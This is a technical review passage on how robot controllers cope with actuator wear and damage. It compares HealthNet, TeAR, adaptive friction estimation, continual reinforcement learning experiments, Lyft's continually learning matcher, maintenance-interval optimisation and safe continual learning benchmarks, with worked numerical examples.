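| Cassie, a two-legged robot | 1–8 of 12 | 3,680 | 84.2% |
| Panda, an arm | 1–4 of 7 | 1,176 | 81.8% |

These win shares somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since the nominal policy had never trained with a weak joint. A fairer comparison is with a policy that trained on the same damage without the health estimate. Zhang and colleagues report average scores for that policy but no win shares. Its average score was lower than the method's in all eleven tasks, for example 16.86 against 52.14 with Cassie on flat ground.

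Their largest gain is 928%, for Cassie with six to eight damaged joints, where the return rose from 3.94 to 40.50. On flat ground, averaged over all levels of damage, it rose from 14.89 to 52.14, or 250%. Both increases are about 37 points, but the first percentage is higher because the nominal policy had almost completely failed, leaving a baseline close to zero. In such cases the new return is more informative than the percentage.

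Damage usually stayed fixed within a run, and Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware and damage that changes over time to future work. The multiplier h also describes friction poorly. If friction absorbs 2 N·m, a 10 N·m command delivers 80% of its torque but a 4 N·m command delivers only 50%, so no single h fits both. Backlash fits even less well, because motion is lost only at reversals.

### Measuring health in service

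On a real robot nobody knows the true h, so HealthNet's estimates would need checking against something else, such as the forwards-and-back friction test. Existing sensors can provide some of the missing information. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) uses the temperature, current and voltage that most small servo motors already report. Its network, TeAR, uses these readings to rescale or shift each command before it reaches the motor controller. When all readings are normal, the correction is exactly zero, so a healthy robot behaves as it did before.

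A test of TeAR used a real five-joint arm, heated by working it under load. With a hot shoulder, the arm lifted an object in 15 of 20 trials without TeAR and 17 of 20 with it. With both the shoulder and wrist hot, it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials without TeAR and 17 of 20 with it. Chance could explain these differences.

The simulated comparisons are larger. Averaged over seven kinds of motor stress, TeAR raised one policy's success rate by 18.3 percentage points, while domain randomization did not raise it and a version of rapid motor adaptation lowered it by 4.3 points. But the simulated motors lost strength along the same curves Sagar and Senanayake had used to train TeAR. When they changed the curves in a separate test on four policies, TeAR raised success from 25.6% to 31.8%, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.1 to 11.2 points. Simply dividing each command by the strength the old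 curves predicted raised success to 30.6%, so most of the benefit came from having a roughly correct model of the motor.

Heat, high current and low voltage are also temporary. Smooth gripper pads and loose gears can leave all three readings normal, and TeAR then does nothing. A stiff joint draws more current, but TeAR learned to treat high current as a sign that a motor is near its limit, not as a sign of friction.

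None of the physical tests described so far used a joint worn by long service. The closest field evidence is a case cited by Sagar and Senanayake. The developers of OpenVLA-OFT, a method for training robots that follow images and written instructions, saw a two-armed robot's success fall sharply between training and a repeat test weeks later. They blamed wear in a few joints.

### Updating a friction estimate

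Adaptive control, which is older than any of these networks, changes one or two numbers in a physical model and leaves the rest of the controller alone. Madsen used it for friction in the joints of a Universal Robots UR5e arm. In slightly simplified form, the estimate for each joint is

F̂ = α₁ · F_model + α₂ · ω,

where F_model is the contact friction that the original model predicts for the present load and ω is the joint's speed. A new joint should have α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. Wear mostly raises α₁, while α₂ absorbs errors in the estimated grease temperature. The controller adds F̂ to the torque command, so it supplies the extra torque before the joint falls behind.

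The software changes each number in proportion to the prediction error. For α₁, a single step is

α₁ ← α₁ + g · F_model · (F − F̂),

where F is the friction inferred from the motor current and g sets the speed of learning. Suppose the model predicts 10 N·m, wear has raised the true friction to 12 N·m, and g is 0.001. The first step moves α₁ from 1 to 1.02, and every later step removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 steps the estimate is within about 0.2 N·m of the truth.

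Madsen added two safeguards. Learning pauses when the joint is almost still, because its motion then provides little information about sliding friction, and α₁ must stay between 0.4 and 1.5. The upper limit keeps bad data from driving the torque ever higher, but the controller then can't fully compensate once contact friction has risen by more than half. An α₁ stuck at 1.5 would be a good reason to inspect the joint.

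To test the method, he started a real arm with deliberately wrong values, such as α₁ = 0.47, and let it learn while carrying 7.5 kg. The values settled within 50 seconds. The improvements in torque prediction and tracking given earlier, 84% and 20%, are reductions in mean squared error, so the typical tracking error fell by only about a tenth. Squared tracking error fell by about 40% in the two joints nearest the base, where errors matter most, and by less than 10% in the three nearest the tool.

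If the shape of the friction curve has changed as well, Scholl and colleagues propose keeping the old model and training a small second network to predict its error. Less than a minute of data from one back-and-forth movement was enough to cut errors by roughly 60 to 70% compared with a conventional friction model, even with loads not in the training data. The correction depends on load and direction but not on joint speed, because a single movement at one speed can't show how friction varies with speed. It should therefore work better for extra contact friction than for thickened grease.

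### Changes that nobody prepared for

Each of these controllers is built to handle the changes included in its simulator or equations, though it can sometimes handle others. With the controller that Kumar and colleagues trained, a commercial four-legged robot carried 12 kg, although the training had stopped at 6 kg. It also succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down a staircase, although the training had included no stairs. However, the heavier load differed from the training loads only in amount, and the robot did fail after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

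Unfamiliar kinds of change are harder to handle, because an estimator can describe them only in terms of the conditions it was designed to detect. HealthNet, for example, has no output for an encoder that has slipped by 2°, so it would have to represent the odd motion as some pattern of weak joints, and the policy would compensate for weakness that isn't there. Adapting to a wrong estimate can also be worse than not adapting. When Son and colleagues had a real arm flip an object, it succeeded in 50% of trials without adaptation and in only 34% with a method that estimated the arm's physical properties during the task. They think forces from touching the object distorted the estimate. Their own module reached 72%, but they warn that unfamiliar contact forces could cause errors in it too.

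These methods therefore suit wear better than unforeseen shocks. Joints of the same model tend to wear in similar ways, so engineers can measure old joints and train the controller for the wear they find. They can also train it for a shock they have anticipated, such as a motor losing power. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that even the broader fault-tolerant walking methods cover "predefined fault settings". *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) addresses conditions outside the original training range by updating the policy.

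Correctly diagnosing a fault doesn't help when the machine lacks the strength to respond. If a joint has 50% of its normal strength and a lift needs 80%, doubling the command is useless because the motor is already at its limit. The policy can shift work to other joints, but those will then wear faster.

Successful compensation also hides wear from anyone who watches only the robot's results. An arm whose controller raises α₁ from 1.0 to 1.4 over three years may place parts as accurately as ever until α₁ reaches its limit, then quickly become less accurate. Operators should log the controller's estimates and compare them with a fixed baseline. They should also monitor the residual after correction, since a large and lasting one suggests a change the controller was not built to handle.

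## Controllers that keep learning after deployment

A controller built before deployment eventually encounters conditions it wasn't prepared for, such as a joint that has worn past the range covered in training. Under train-then-fix, engineers then collect new data and retrain the policy. A continual learner instead keeps updating its policy for as long as the machine runs.

### When the best agent never stops learning

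Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as a search through the policies an agent could adopt. They call a problem continual if the best agents never end that search. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of 64 adjustable weights. If the training rule shrinks its updates to zero, the weights settle and the search ends. The agent is a continual learner if the rule instead keeps adjusting the size of its updates so that they never reach zero.

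Behdin and colleagues apply this idea to what they call measurable deployment, where the controller cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity, computing time and data it has, but still receives a reward signal that measures its performance. In that case, no policy it can reach is best in every situation it will meet, so the best agent keeps using the reward to change its policy.

The argument depends heavily on which policies count as reachable. A frozen policy that receives a good estimate of each joint's health can cope with many degrees of wear, and if the wear stays within the range it trained on, the policy may be close enough to optimal that learning can stop. The argument is also about the best possible agent, whereas a real learning algorithm can make a working policy worse. Experiments are therefore needed to decide whether a given robot should keep learning.

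### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues' own experiment uses a simulated rod, hinged at one end, which the controller must swing upright and hold there. At each step the rod's turning speed v changes according to

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + (3g/(2l) · yₜ + 3/(ml²) · Aₜ − bₜ · vₜ) · Δt,

where m and l are the rod's mass and length, A is the motor torque, and y is the position coordinate that determines how strongly gravity turns the rod. The damping coefficient b stands for rust in the hinge. It grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise, and the controller does not observe it. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1v² + 0.001A²), where θ is the angle from upright, so it is highest when the rod stands still and upright without any torque.

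The learner estimated the long-term value of seven torque levels in each situation and updated these estimates with a fixed step size of 0.1. It ran for a single episode of 250,000 steps, and nobody reset the rod if it fell. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues copied the learner's policy and ran the copy without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the copies did as well as the learner once the learner had settled. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse, while the learner stayed near the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

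The equation helps to explain the failures. The damping term bv is zero when the rod is still, so a frozen policy can keep an already balanced rod upright. It has trouble once the rod falls and has to swing back up. If m and l are both 1, b is 0.5 and the rod turns at a speed of 4, overcoming the rust takes an extra torque of about 0.67. A policy trained on a clean hinge has never learned to supply that extra torque.

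The experiment clearly shows that a frozen policy can fail as friction grows, but it is a weak test of the alternatives. Behdin and colleagues did not test a robust policy trained across the whole range of damping, or one that estimates b from recent motion. They also did not try refreshing the copies more often. If each copy is used until the next replaces it, the policy in use is on average 15,000 steps old, and a shorter interval would shrink the gap. They say that tuning the learning rate might shrink it too. The simulation also has no shocks and no safety limits on what the learner may try, and its reward is always immediate and correct.

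### How large each update should be

A fixed step size keeps the learner from settling, but its value matters a great deal. The simplest case is an exponential average, which estimates a changing quantity, such as a joint's friction, from noisy readings:

estimate ← estimate + a · (reading − estimate).

Suppose the true value rises by d per reading. Once the estimate has caught the trend, it must also rise by d per reading. Each update moves it by a times the gap, so the gap before an update is d/a. The update then closes d of that gap, which leaves a steady lag of

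d/a − d = d(1 − a)/a.

A small a therefore makes the estimate lag far behind the trend, while a large a makes it follow the trend closely but also follow the noise. If the readings have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the estimate has standard deviation σ√(a/(2 − a)). The table assumes that friction rises by 0.01 N·m per reading and that σ = 1 N·m. The last column combines lag and noise by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

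| Step size a | Lag | Noise in the estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 N·m | 0.58 N·m | 0.58 N·m |
| 0.07 | 0.13 N·m | 0.19 N·m | 0.23 N·m |
| 0.01 | 0.99 N·m | 0.07 N·m | 0.99 N·m |

For small steps, the best step size a is about (2d/σ)^(2/3), which is 0.07 here. If the friction rises eight times more slowly, the best a falls to about a quarter of that.

A fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of the error from a sudden shock remains after n readings, where a is the step size. Removing 90% of the error takes 32 readings with a = 0.07 and four with a = 0.5. No single step size suits both wear and shocks, which is one reason to let a change detector raise the step size temporarily.

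In a neural network, a step that is too large can ruin the policy. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, studied simulated robots that update after every step and then discard the data. They compared Adam, a very common rule for setting step sizes, with a rule that caps each update at

a ≤ 1 / (κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁).

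Here δ is the error in the predicted reward, z records how much each weight contributed to recent predictions, and κ is a constant. The update changes the weights by aδz, so the cap keeps the sum of all the changes below 1/κ, however large the error is. After a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of one leg, the learner with the cap reached a peak success rate of 94%, compared with 19% for Adam. The learners also differed in how they assigned credit to earlier actions, so the cap may not account for the whole gap.

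### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

Updating a network for new conditions changes weights it also needed for the old ones, and the result is called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix old data into the training, but the store of old data grows with every new task (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*).

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, trained a controller for a simulated group of servers to decide how long to wait before sending a second copy of a slow request to another server. The best waiting time depended on the workload, and when an earlier workload came back, a single learner had forgotten how to handle it. They solved this by training a separate policy for each workload and switching between them, which often worked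 better than training one policy on all the past data. Someone who knew the system had to choose which features identify a workload, because generic change detectors did badly on realistic workloads.

A controller that keeps adapting to a wearing joint may forget how to handle earlier conditions. Although wear does not reverse by itself, a replacement gearbox or a cold morning can bring those conditions back, so keeping a copy of the original policy is an easy precaution.

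A network can also lose plasticity, which *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes as a gradual decline in learning ability during training. The paper traces part of this loss to weakening gradients, which determine how much each weight changes. Gradients can weaken in a common type of network unit, whose output h lies between −1 and 1 and whose gradient is proportional to 1 − h². At an output of 0.5, the factor 1 − h² is 0.75. If training pushes the output to 0.99, the factor falls to about 0.02, and the weights feeding the unit change almost 40 times more slowly.

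One remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the units that contribute least. In Vitchutripop and colleagues' tests, a learner with these resets started recovering first after the robot's goals moved, but it had also lost the most performance beforehand, while nothing was changing. Another remedy, layer normalization, rescales the signals inside the network at every step and gave the best results on most of their tasks.

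The effect of noise on plasticity is less settled. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could help preserve it in easier ones. In the noisiest hard settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than lost plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in the policy also has a significant effect. Resetting parts of the network therefore may not fix a robot whose learning has stalled.

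### One worn machine, one stream of data

A worn robot produces only one stream of data, and the early part of it was recorded when the robot was less worn. Störck and colleagues designed a method for this situation.

Their concern is with learners that store a value for each state and action, meaning the total future reward they expect from there. When the machine stops visiting a state, nothing corrects its stored value, which may be far too high for the machine as it is now. Their method, Space-sampled Value Decay, picks states at random and pulls their values towards a baseline b:

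Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · b.

With η = 0.01 and b = 0, a stored value of 80 falls to about 29 after 100 such updates. Real experience keeps correcting the values of states the machine still visits, so the decay mainly affects states it no longer visits.

Störck and colleagues also derive when forgetting is worthwhile. If the true value changes by at most Δ per step and the stored value was exact when the machine last visited, the stored value may be wrong by up to Δτ after τ steps. By their error bound, keeping the old value is better until Δτ exceeds the distance between the true value and the baseline, after which forgetting completely is better. If Δ is 0.1 and the baseline is 50 away from the true value, forgetting is better after 500 steps. They use gradual decay because a controller seldom knows either number.

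They tested the method on six simulated tasks with drift, such as a car that must swing its way out of a valley as its engine weakens. Adding the decay improved the underlying algorithm on all six. The version with decay also had the best average rank of the methods compared, but its lead was not statistically significant. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discards its data after each update, ranked close behind and had the highest return on three tasks. The decay also helped on tasks without drift, so some of its benefit is probably unrelated to outdated information.

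Choosing the baseline requires care on a real robot. In the car task every step gives a negative reward, so a baseline of zero makes neglected states look attractive. The car explores them again and finds the longer swings that a weak engine needs. A robot arm that explores unvisited states could hit something. The method also needs a way to pick realistic states, which is straightforward for a few joint angles but hard for camera images.

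### Relearning after a fault

Learning from one machine also takes time. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues tested six faults in simulated robots, including a hip joint limited to a sixth of its range, a leg link broken in half and a shoulder sensor stuck at one reading. They compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored data, and ran each experiment 30 times. When the fault occurred, each learner either kept or discarded its trained network and its stored data.

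Whether old knowledge helps a controller recover depends on the algorithm and the fault. PPO generally recovered fastest when it kept its network, except with the stuck sensor, probably because the old policy relied on a reading that had become meaningless. SAC usually did best early on if it discarded everything and started again.

Schoepp and colleagues report adaptation "within minutes", but this depends on the speed of the simulator. With the four-legged robot, PPO took 3 million time steps in 30 minutes, or almost 1,700 per second. A physical robot running at 20 time steps per second would need about 42 hours, and it would stumble for much of that time and wear its other joints.

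Domberg and Schildbach needed far fewer steps because their controller trains mostly on sequences that its world model generates. When a residual triggers fine-tuning, the robot keeps operating and stores only data from after the change. The software refits the world model to these data, then uses it to train the policy. Fine-tuning stops when the residuals, the reward and several internal measures have all levelled off, since the policy can appear to have converged while the model is still improving.

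The simulated walker with a damaged joint was walking again within 10,000 steps, though it still tripped occasionally. The four-legged robot with a slowed hind leg regained a stable gait after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In one run the measures never settled and the software stopped the attempt. The model car, moved from simulation to a real track, drove steadily after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and took about 40,000 steps to regain the reward it had earned in simulation. With socks on its rear wheels, it needed another 10,000 steps to adapt and learned to drive more slowly.

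These are among the most encouraging results for learning on a single machine, partly because one of the machines was real. The car crashed before it adapted, but a crash matters little at one-tenth scale. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that almost any change is learnable given enough time. Their evidence is that larger changes took longer to learn, but they tested only a few abrupt changes and no slow wear.

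Vitchutripop and colleagues followed their simulated robots for longer, 1.5 million steps after each change, and measured success over 50 trials every 10,000 steps. For each task, the table gives results for the variant with the highest peak success.

| Change | Frozen policy | Peak success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, one leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 75% |
| Four-legged robot, goals moved | 0% | 85% | 44% |
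| Four-legged robot, slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% |
| Arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 0% | 78% | 23% |
| Humanoid carrying a box, impaired joints | 8% | 25% | 12% |

On the four-legged robot, learners that updated at every step clearly outperformed PPO, which collected a batch of data before each update. But the average is a better guide than the peak to the performance a factory would get, because the peak is the best of 150 measurements and an operator would not know at the time which one that was. With the cube, every variant recovered, peaked and then declined to about 20%, although the task had not changed again. The floor test is also hard to relate to a real floor, because it used a friction coefficient of −1.8 and real coefficients cannot be negative.

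### Updating a robot between attempts

A robot can also learn in batches between attempts at its work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, Robo-COP, in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*. A language model directs the robot and keeps written notes on what has worked. It can call a general-purpose policy that works from images and instructions, or use scripted motions. The system retrains the policy on successful steps from its own attempts, even attempts that failed overall. It adopts a new version only after trying it on the job.

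On ten simulated tasks, each with 100 attempts to learn from, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of later tests, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy. Robo-COP trained 12 new versions and rejected five. Retraining after every 30 attempts and adopting every new version gave only 65.8%, so unchecked updates can cancel most of the benefit of learning.

Results varied widely between tasks. On a block-sorting task, all the learning systems got worse late in deployment. The system with the frozen policy had succeeded in 61% of its 100 attempts, but succeeded in only 6% of the later tests. Its network had not changed, so its accumulated notes are the likely cause. Robo-COP reached 60% on that task, and without this difference its average advantage falls from 9 points to 4. Robo-COP adopted updates on six tasks, and on three of them it finished behind the system with the frozen policy.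 Each result comes from a single learning run.

On three tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. All of the gain came from one task, where successes doubled from 7 to 14 out of 20 tests. None of the experiments involved worn or damaged hardware, so they are evidence about learning after deployment in general, and only indirectly about adapting to wear.

### Lyft's matching of drivers and riders

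The best-documented continual learner in commercial use is software that matches drivers to riders, so it has no mechanical parts to wear out. The ride-hailing company Lyft began using it in 2021, and it learns from every trip. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) that the project began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand collapsed and then recovered unevenly from city to city. Earlier learning systems for this job trained on historical data, then ran unchanged for about a week.

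Lyft's system estimates the value V of a driver at each place and time, meaning what that driver can expect to earn over the following hours. After a match it updates the estimate by

V(here) ← V(here) + a · (fare + V(destination) − V(here)),

leaving out a discount for later earnings. If V is $200 here and $210 at the destination, the fare is $20 and a is 0.1, the estimate rises by $3. While a driver waits without a fare, the estimate falls. During the New Year's Eve shortage of drivers in Miami, the values rose above those of the previous week and came back down a few days later, without anyone retraining the system.

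Lyft could not test the system by giving it to half of its users, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. Lyft instead switched the system on and off across whole regions. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the tests ran for weeks. With the system on, requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. The company estimates the gain at more than $30 million a year.

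Behdin and colleagues cite this as a success for continual learning, and it does show that such a system can run reliably at large scale. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constant updates, because Lyft compared the new system with its previous matching method, which did not account for drivers' later earnings. A fixed table of driver values might have captured much of the improvement. A test against values refreshed once a week would have separated the effect of constant updates from the effect of accounting for later earnings.

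Lyft's problem is also easier than a robot's. Its system gets a clear reward from every fare and learns from hundreds of millions of trips a year, and a bad match delays someone by a few minutes. Even so, Azagirre and colleagues chose a simple formula over a deep network because they wanted to understand what the system was doing, and they write that an algorithm that can change itself is hard to trust.

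### Is periodic retraining enough?

Behdin and colleagues largely accept the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They reply that retraining is also a way of learning, but people usually decide when it happens and what it should fix, whereas a continual learner decides from its own experience. Their other production example, Cursor Tab, makes this distinction even less clear because it is retrained periodically, but at very short intervals. The tool suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers release a version trained on fresh user reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. One of these updates led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

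How often a robot's controller should learn depends on how much conditions change between updates. Suppose wear raises a joint's friction coefficient steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 over five years. With monthly retraining, the coefficient changes by only about 0.007 between updates, and ordinary feedback can correct an error that small. Slow wear alone is therefore a weak reason for learning at every step. Faster learning is more useful after a shock, or when a gearbox enters its final period of rapid wear.

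A more serious objection is that the reward may be rare, late or missing after deployment. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which engineers can surround with instruments in a test facility but which gets only occasional feedback in a home. They reply that a learner can sometimes handle a delay by using its own estimates of how promising each situation is. They agree that a learner with no reward at all has nothing to learn from, and they limit their claim to cases with a trustworthy signal.

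That limit excludes many robots. An arm that places parts receives no reward unless a camera or a later inspection checks the placement. It can still update a friction model by comparing each prediction with the measured motor current. But if its encoder slips, the friction model may remain accurate while every part lands in the wrong place.

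## Choosing when to repair, fall back or allow an update

If an encoder slips, a technician can usually reset it in minutes, which is better than waiting for the controller to learn to compensate for the error. When operators find a change, they can service the affected part, use it less, slow or stop the machine, or change the policy. The choice depends mostly on how quickly the fault is getting worse and how serious a failure would be.

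### Setting the inspection interval and the replacement limit

Waiting for a part to fail makes sense for a cheap gripper pad. Replacing parts on fixed dates prevents more failures but wastes parts that have worn slowly. Under condition-based maintenance, technicians service a part when measurements show that it needs work. They have to decide how often to inspect and how much wear to accept.

The limit for preventive replacement must be lower than the failure limit, because the part keeps wearing until the next inspection. Suppose a joint fails at 5 mm of wear and wears by at most 0.5 mm between inspections. Replacing it at the first inspection that finds at least 4.5 mm of wear prevents every failure from wear alone. If technicians inspect half as often, they must lower the limit to 4 mm, which means replacing joints that have more life left. They must lower it further if the measurements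 are uncertain.

Song and colleagues choose the interval and the limit together by minimizing the average cost per hour:

cost rate = (C_I · N + C_D · D + C_R) / K.

K is the expected time between replacements, N the expected number of inspections in that time, and D the expected hours between a failure and the inspection that reveals it. C_I is the cost of an inspection, C_D the cost of an hour of downtime and C_R the cost of a replacement. The chances of failure come from the paper's model of competing wear and shocks.

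The example is a sealed micro-machine with four parts. Technicians can't replace the parts individually, so they have to replace the whole machine. An inspection costs $1, a replacement $100 and an hour of downtime $20,000. Most of the wear and shock values are assumptions.

| Inspection interval | Preventive limit as a share of the failure limit | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 hours, fixed in advance | 11–12% | $305 |
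| 24 hours, fixed in advance | 33–37% | $228 |
| 44.7 hours, chosen by the optimizer | 21–24% | $190 |

Inspecting more often lets technicians leave parts in service longer, as the limits show. But the last two costs are hard to reconcile. Even if every 24-hour inspection led to a replacement, inspection and replacement together would cost only $101 every 24 hours, or about $4 an hour, so nearly all of the $228 must come from downtime. More frequent inspection should reduce downtime because technicians find each failure sooner. The optimizer may have missed the best limits for the 24-hour schedule, and the best interval for these costs is probably shorter than 44.7 hours.

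In a second example with four different parts, the best replacement limits ranged from 21% of the failure limit to 97% for the part that wore most slowly. A uniform rule such as "replace at 80%" would replace some parts too late and others too early.

### Sparing a worn joint

If a spare part is weeks away, the robot may be able to use the worn joint less. Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT*, adapt a common path planner for this purpose. The planner builds a tree of collision-free arm positions from random samples and looks for the cheapest route through it. In the new version, the cost of a movement is

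Σ |Δqⱼ| + Σ γⱼ · |Δqⱼ| / RULⱼ,

where Δqⱼ is the rotation of joint j and RULⱼ its remaining useful life. The weight γⱼ is larger for joints with less life left. After each task, the software reduces each joint's remaining life according to how far the joint turned.

They tested the planner on a simulated six-joint arm that moved objects between random positions. When one joint started with a tenth of the others' remaining life, the arm completed about 28 tasks before that joint failed, up from 19 with the ordinary planner. Under two other assumed wear curves, the number rose from 33 to 52 and from 74 to 112. The gains ranged from 48% to 57%. When all the joints started healthy, the weakest had only 0.5 to 4.1% more life left after 80 tasks than with the ordinary planner.

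The health estimates may not account for all of this gain. The ordinary planner minimized straight-line distance in the space of joint angles. The new one adds up the rotation of every joint, which is what the simulation counted as wear. With the published settings, the health term initially increases the penalty for moving the weak joint by only about 5%. Testing a planner that minimized total rotation but ignored health would show how much the health term contributes.

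Rotation also doesn't fully measure wear, since a short movement under a heavy load can do more damage than a long one without a load. In some jobs, such as following a weld seam, the planner has little choice of path.

Slowing down is another way to gain time. Moving along the same path at half the speed cuts the torque needed for acceleration to a quarter, but the torque needed to resist gravity stays the same. Slowing down therefore helps a fast packing arm more than one that lifts heavy castings slowly.

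### A repair also changes the machine

Suppose the friction correction in Madsen's controller has risen to α₁ = 1.4 by the time a technician replaces the worn gearbox. The new gearbox has 10 N·m of contact friction, as the original model predicts. The controller still supplies 14 N·m, and the extra 4 N·m pushes the joint ahead of its target until feedback or further learning corrects the error. The technician should reset α₁ to 1 and check the encoder before the arm returns to full speed.

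Neural controllers have the same problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that repeatedly lost and regained legs. Rewards fell after repairs as well as after damage.

### When compensation hides wear

Compensating for wear hides it and also uses up the machine's spare capacity. Suppose a joint's motor can supply 20 N·m, and a lift takes 12 N·m plus friction. With 2 N·m of friction, the motor has 6 N·m to spare. If wear raises the friction to 6 N·m, the arm still follows the same path, but the motor has only 2 N·m to spare. The worn joint would then stall on a heavier part that needs another 3 N·m, which the new joint could have lifted.

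Some fault-tolerant designs also deliberately hide a fault from the controller. In *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013), extra software translates between the controller and the damaged machine, so the controller can operate as if the machine were healthy. Engineers can then keep the original controller, but they can no longer use its signals to judge the machine's condition.

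In a power-system example from *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a fault-tolerant controller kept the voltage acceptable after the equipment lost some capacity at 100 seconds. After a second loss at 150 seconds, the voltage settled at a lower level. When the load changed at 200 seconds, the controller had too little capacity left, and the voltage fell below 90% of its nominal value.

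Operators should therefore monitor the reserve, for example by recording the gap between each motor's peak torque and its limit. Engineers can also calculate in advance how much degradation a design can tolerate. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given H2/H∞ Performance* (2024) does this for linear models by finding the controller that tolerates the most degradation while meeting a chosen performance standard.

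Slower recovery from small disturbances is another warning sign. If a fraction r of a disturbance remains after each control step, halving the disturbance takes ln 0.5 / ln r steps, which is one step when r is 0.5, about seven when r is 0.9 and 69 when r is 0.99. At r = 1 the disturbance never dies away. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) discusses this slowing as a sign that wear, damage or a software change is making a controlled system unstable. It cautions that the controller's own influence makes the exact moment of instability hard to identify. A check on the reserve is still needed, because a motor may correct small disturbances quickly until a heavy load exceeds its limit.

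### Is a fixed policy safer?

The case for a frozen policy is that engineers can test it exhaustively before deployment and list the ways it fails, while a learner may behave differently after its last test. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is no safer, because it either degrades as conditions change or needs people to intervene, which carries its own risks. They add that a learner might be able to adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch.

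The choice depends heavily on how quickly a test goes out of date. A test covers one policy on a machine in a particular condition, so its result becomes less reliable when either changes. Wear usually changes a machine over months, and an operator can repeat the test at each inspection, but a learner can change its behaviour within minutes.

Repair also strengthens the case for keeping the policy frozen, because a new gearbox brings the machine close to the condition in which engineers tested it. The Rusting Pendulum experiment does not include repairs such as oiling the hinge. Learning is more attractive when nobody can reach the machine to repair it, or when a repair would not help because the surroundings have changed.

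### Learning within safety limits

Coursey and colleagues tested whether a learner can adapt to new conditions, remember old ones and obey safety limits at the same time. They used three simulated benchmarks:

- a two-legged "half-cheetah" that loses and regains a leg and must not run faster than 3.2 m/s
- a four-legged "ant" that loses and regains pairs of legs and must not exceed 2.6 m/s
- an arm that turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug

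Conditions changed every million steps for the first two robots, and the arm's task changed every two million.

They compared eight methods, with five runs of each. PPO, the standard algorithm, takes no special measures against unsafe behaviour or forgetting. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID restrict safety violations. Experience replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) are designed to reduce forgetting. EWC does so by adding a penalty to the training loss:

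Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

θᵢ is a network weight, θᵢ* its value after an earlier task, and Fᵢ a measure of how important it was to that task. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes important weights harder to change. Coursey and colleagues' own method, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Their other method, CF-EWC, gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

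In the table, forgetting is the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, as a share of the reward gained by learning. Safety cost counts speeding in the cheetah task and measures how far the mug tilts in the arm task. The table leaves out PPO-Lag. It also leaves out experience replay, which ran out of memory on two of the benchmarks.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: safety cost |
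|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping safety limits is in fundamental tension with avoiding forgetting. CPO fits this conclusion, since it cut the cheetah's safety cost by 93% but forgot more than twice as much as PPO. The other results support it less clearly. CPPO-PID was nearly as safe as CPO and forgot no more than PPO, while Safe EWC was safer than PPO and forgot less. With the ant, most methods forgot very little.

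The arm shows a stronger conflict, between safety and completing the task. Safe EWC had less than a quarter of PPO's safety cost but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. CPO remained useful, but its safety violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when that task returned later, although the rule about the mug never changed.

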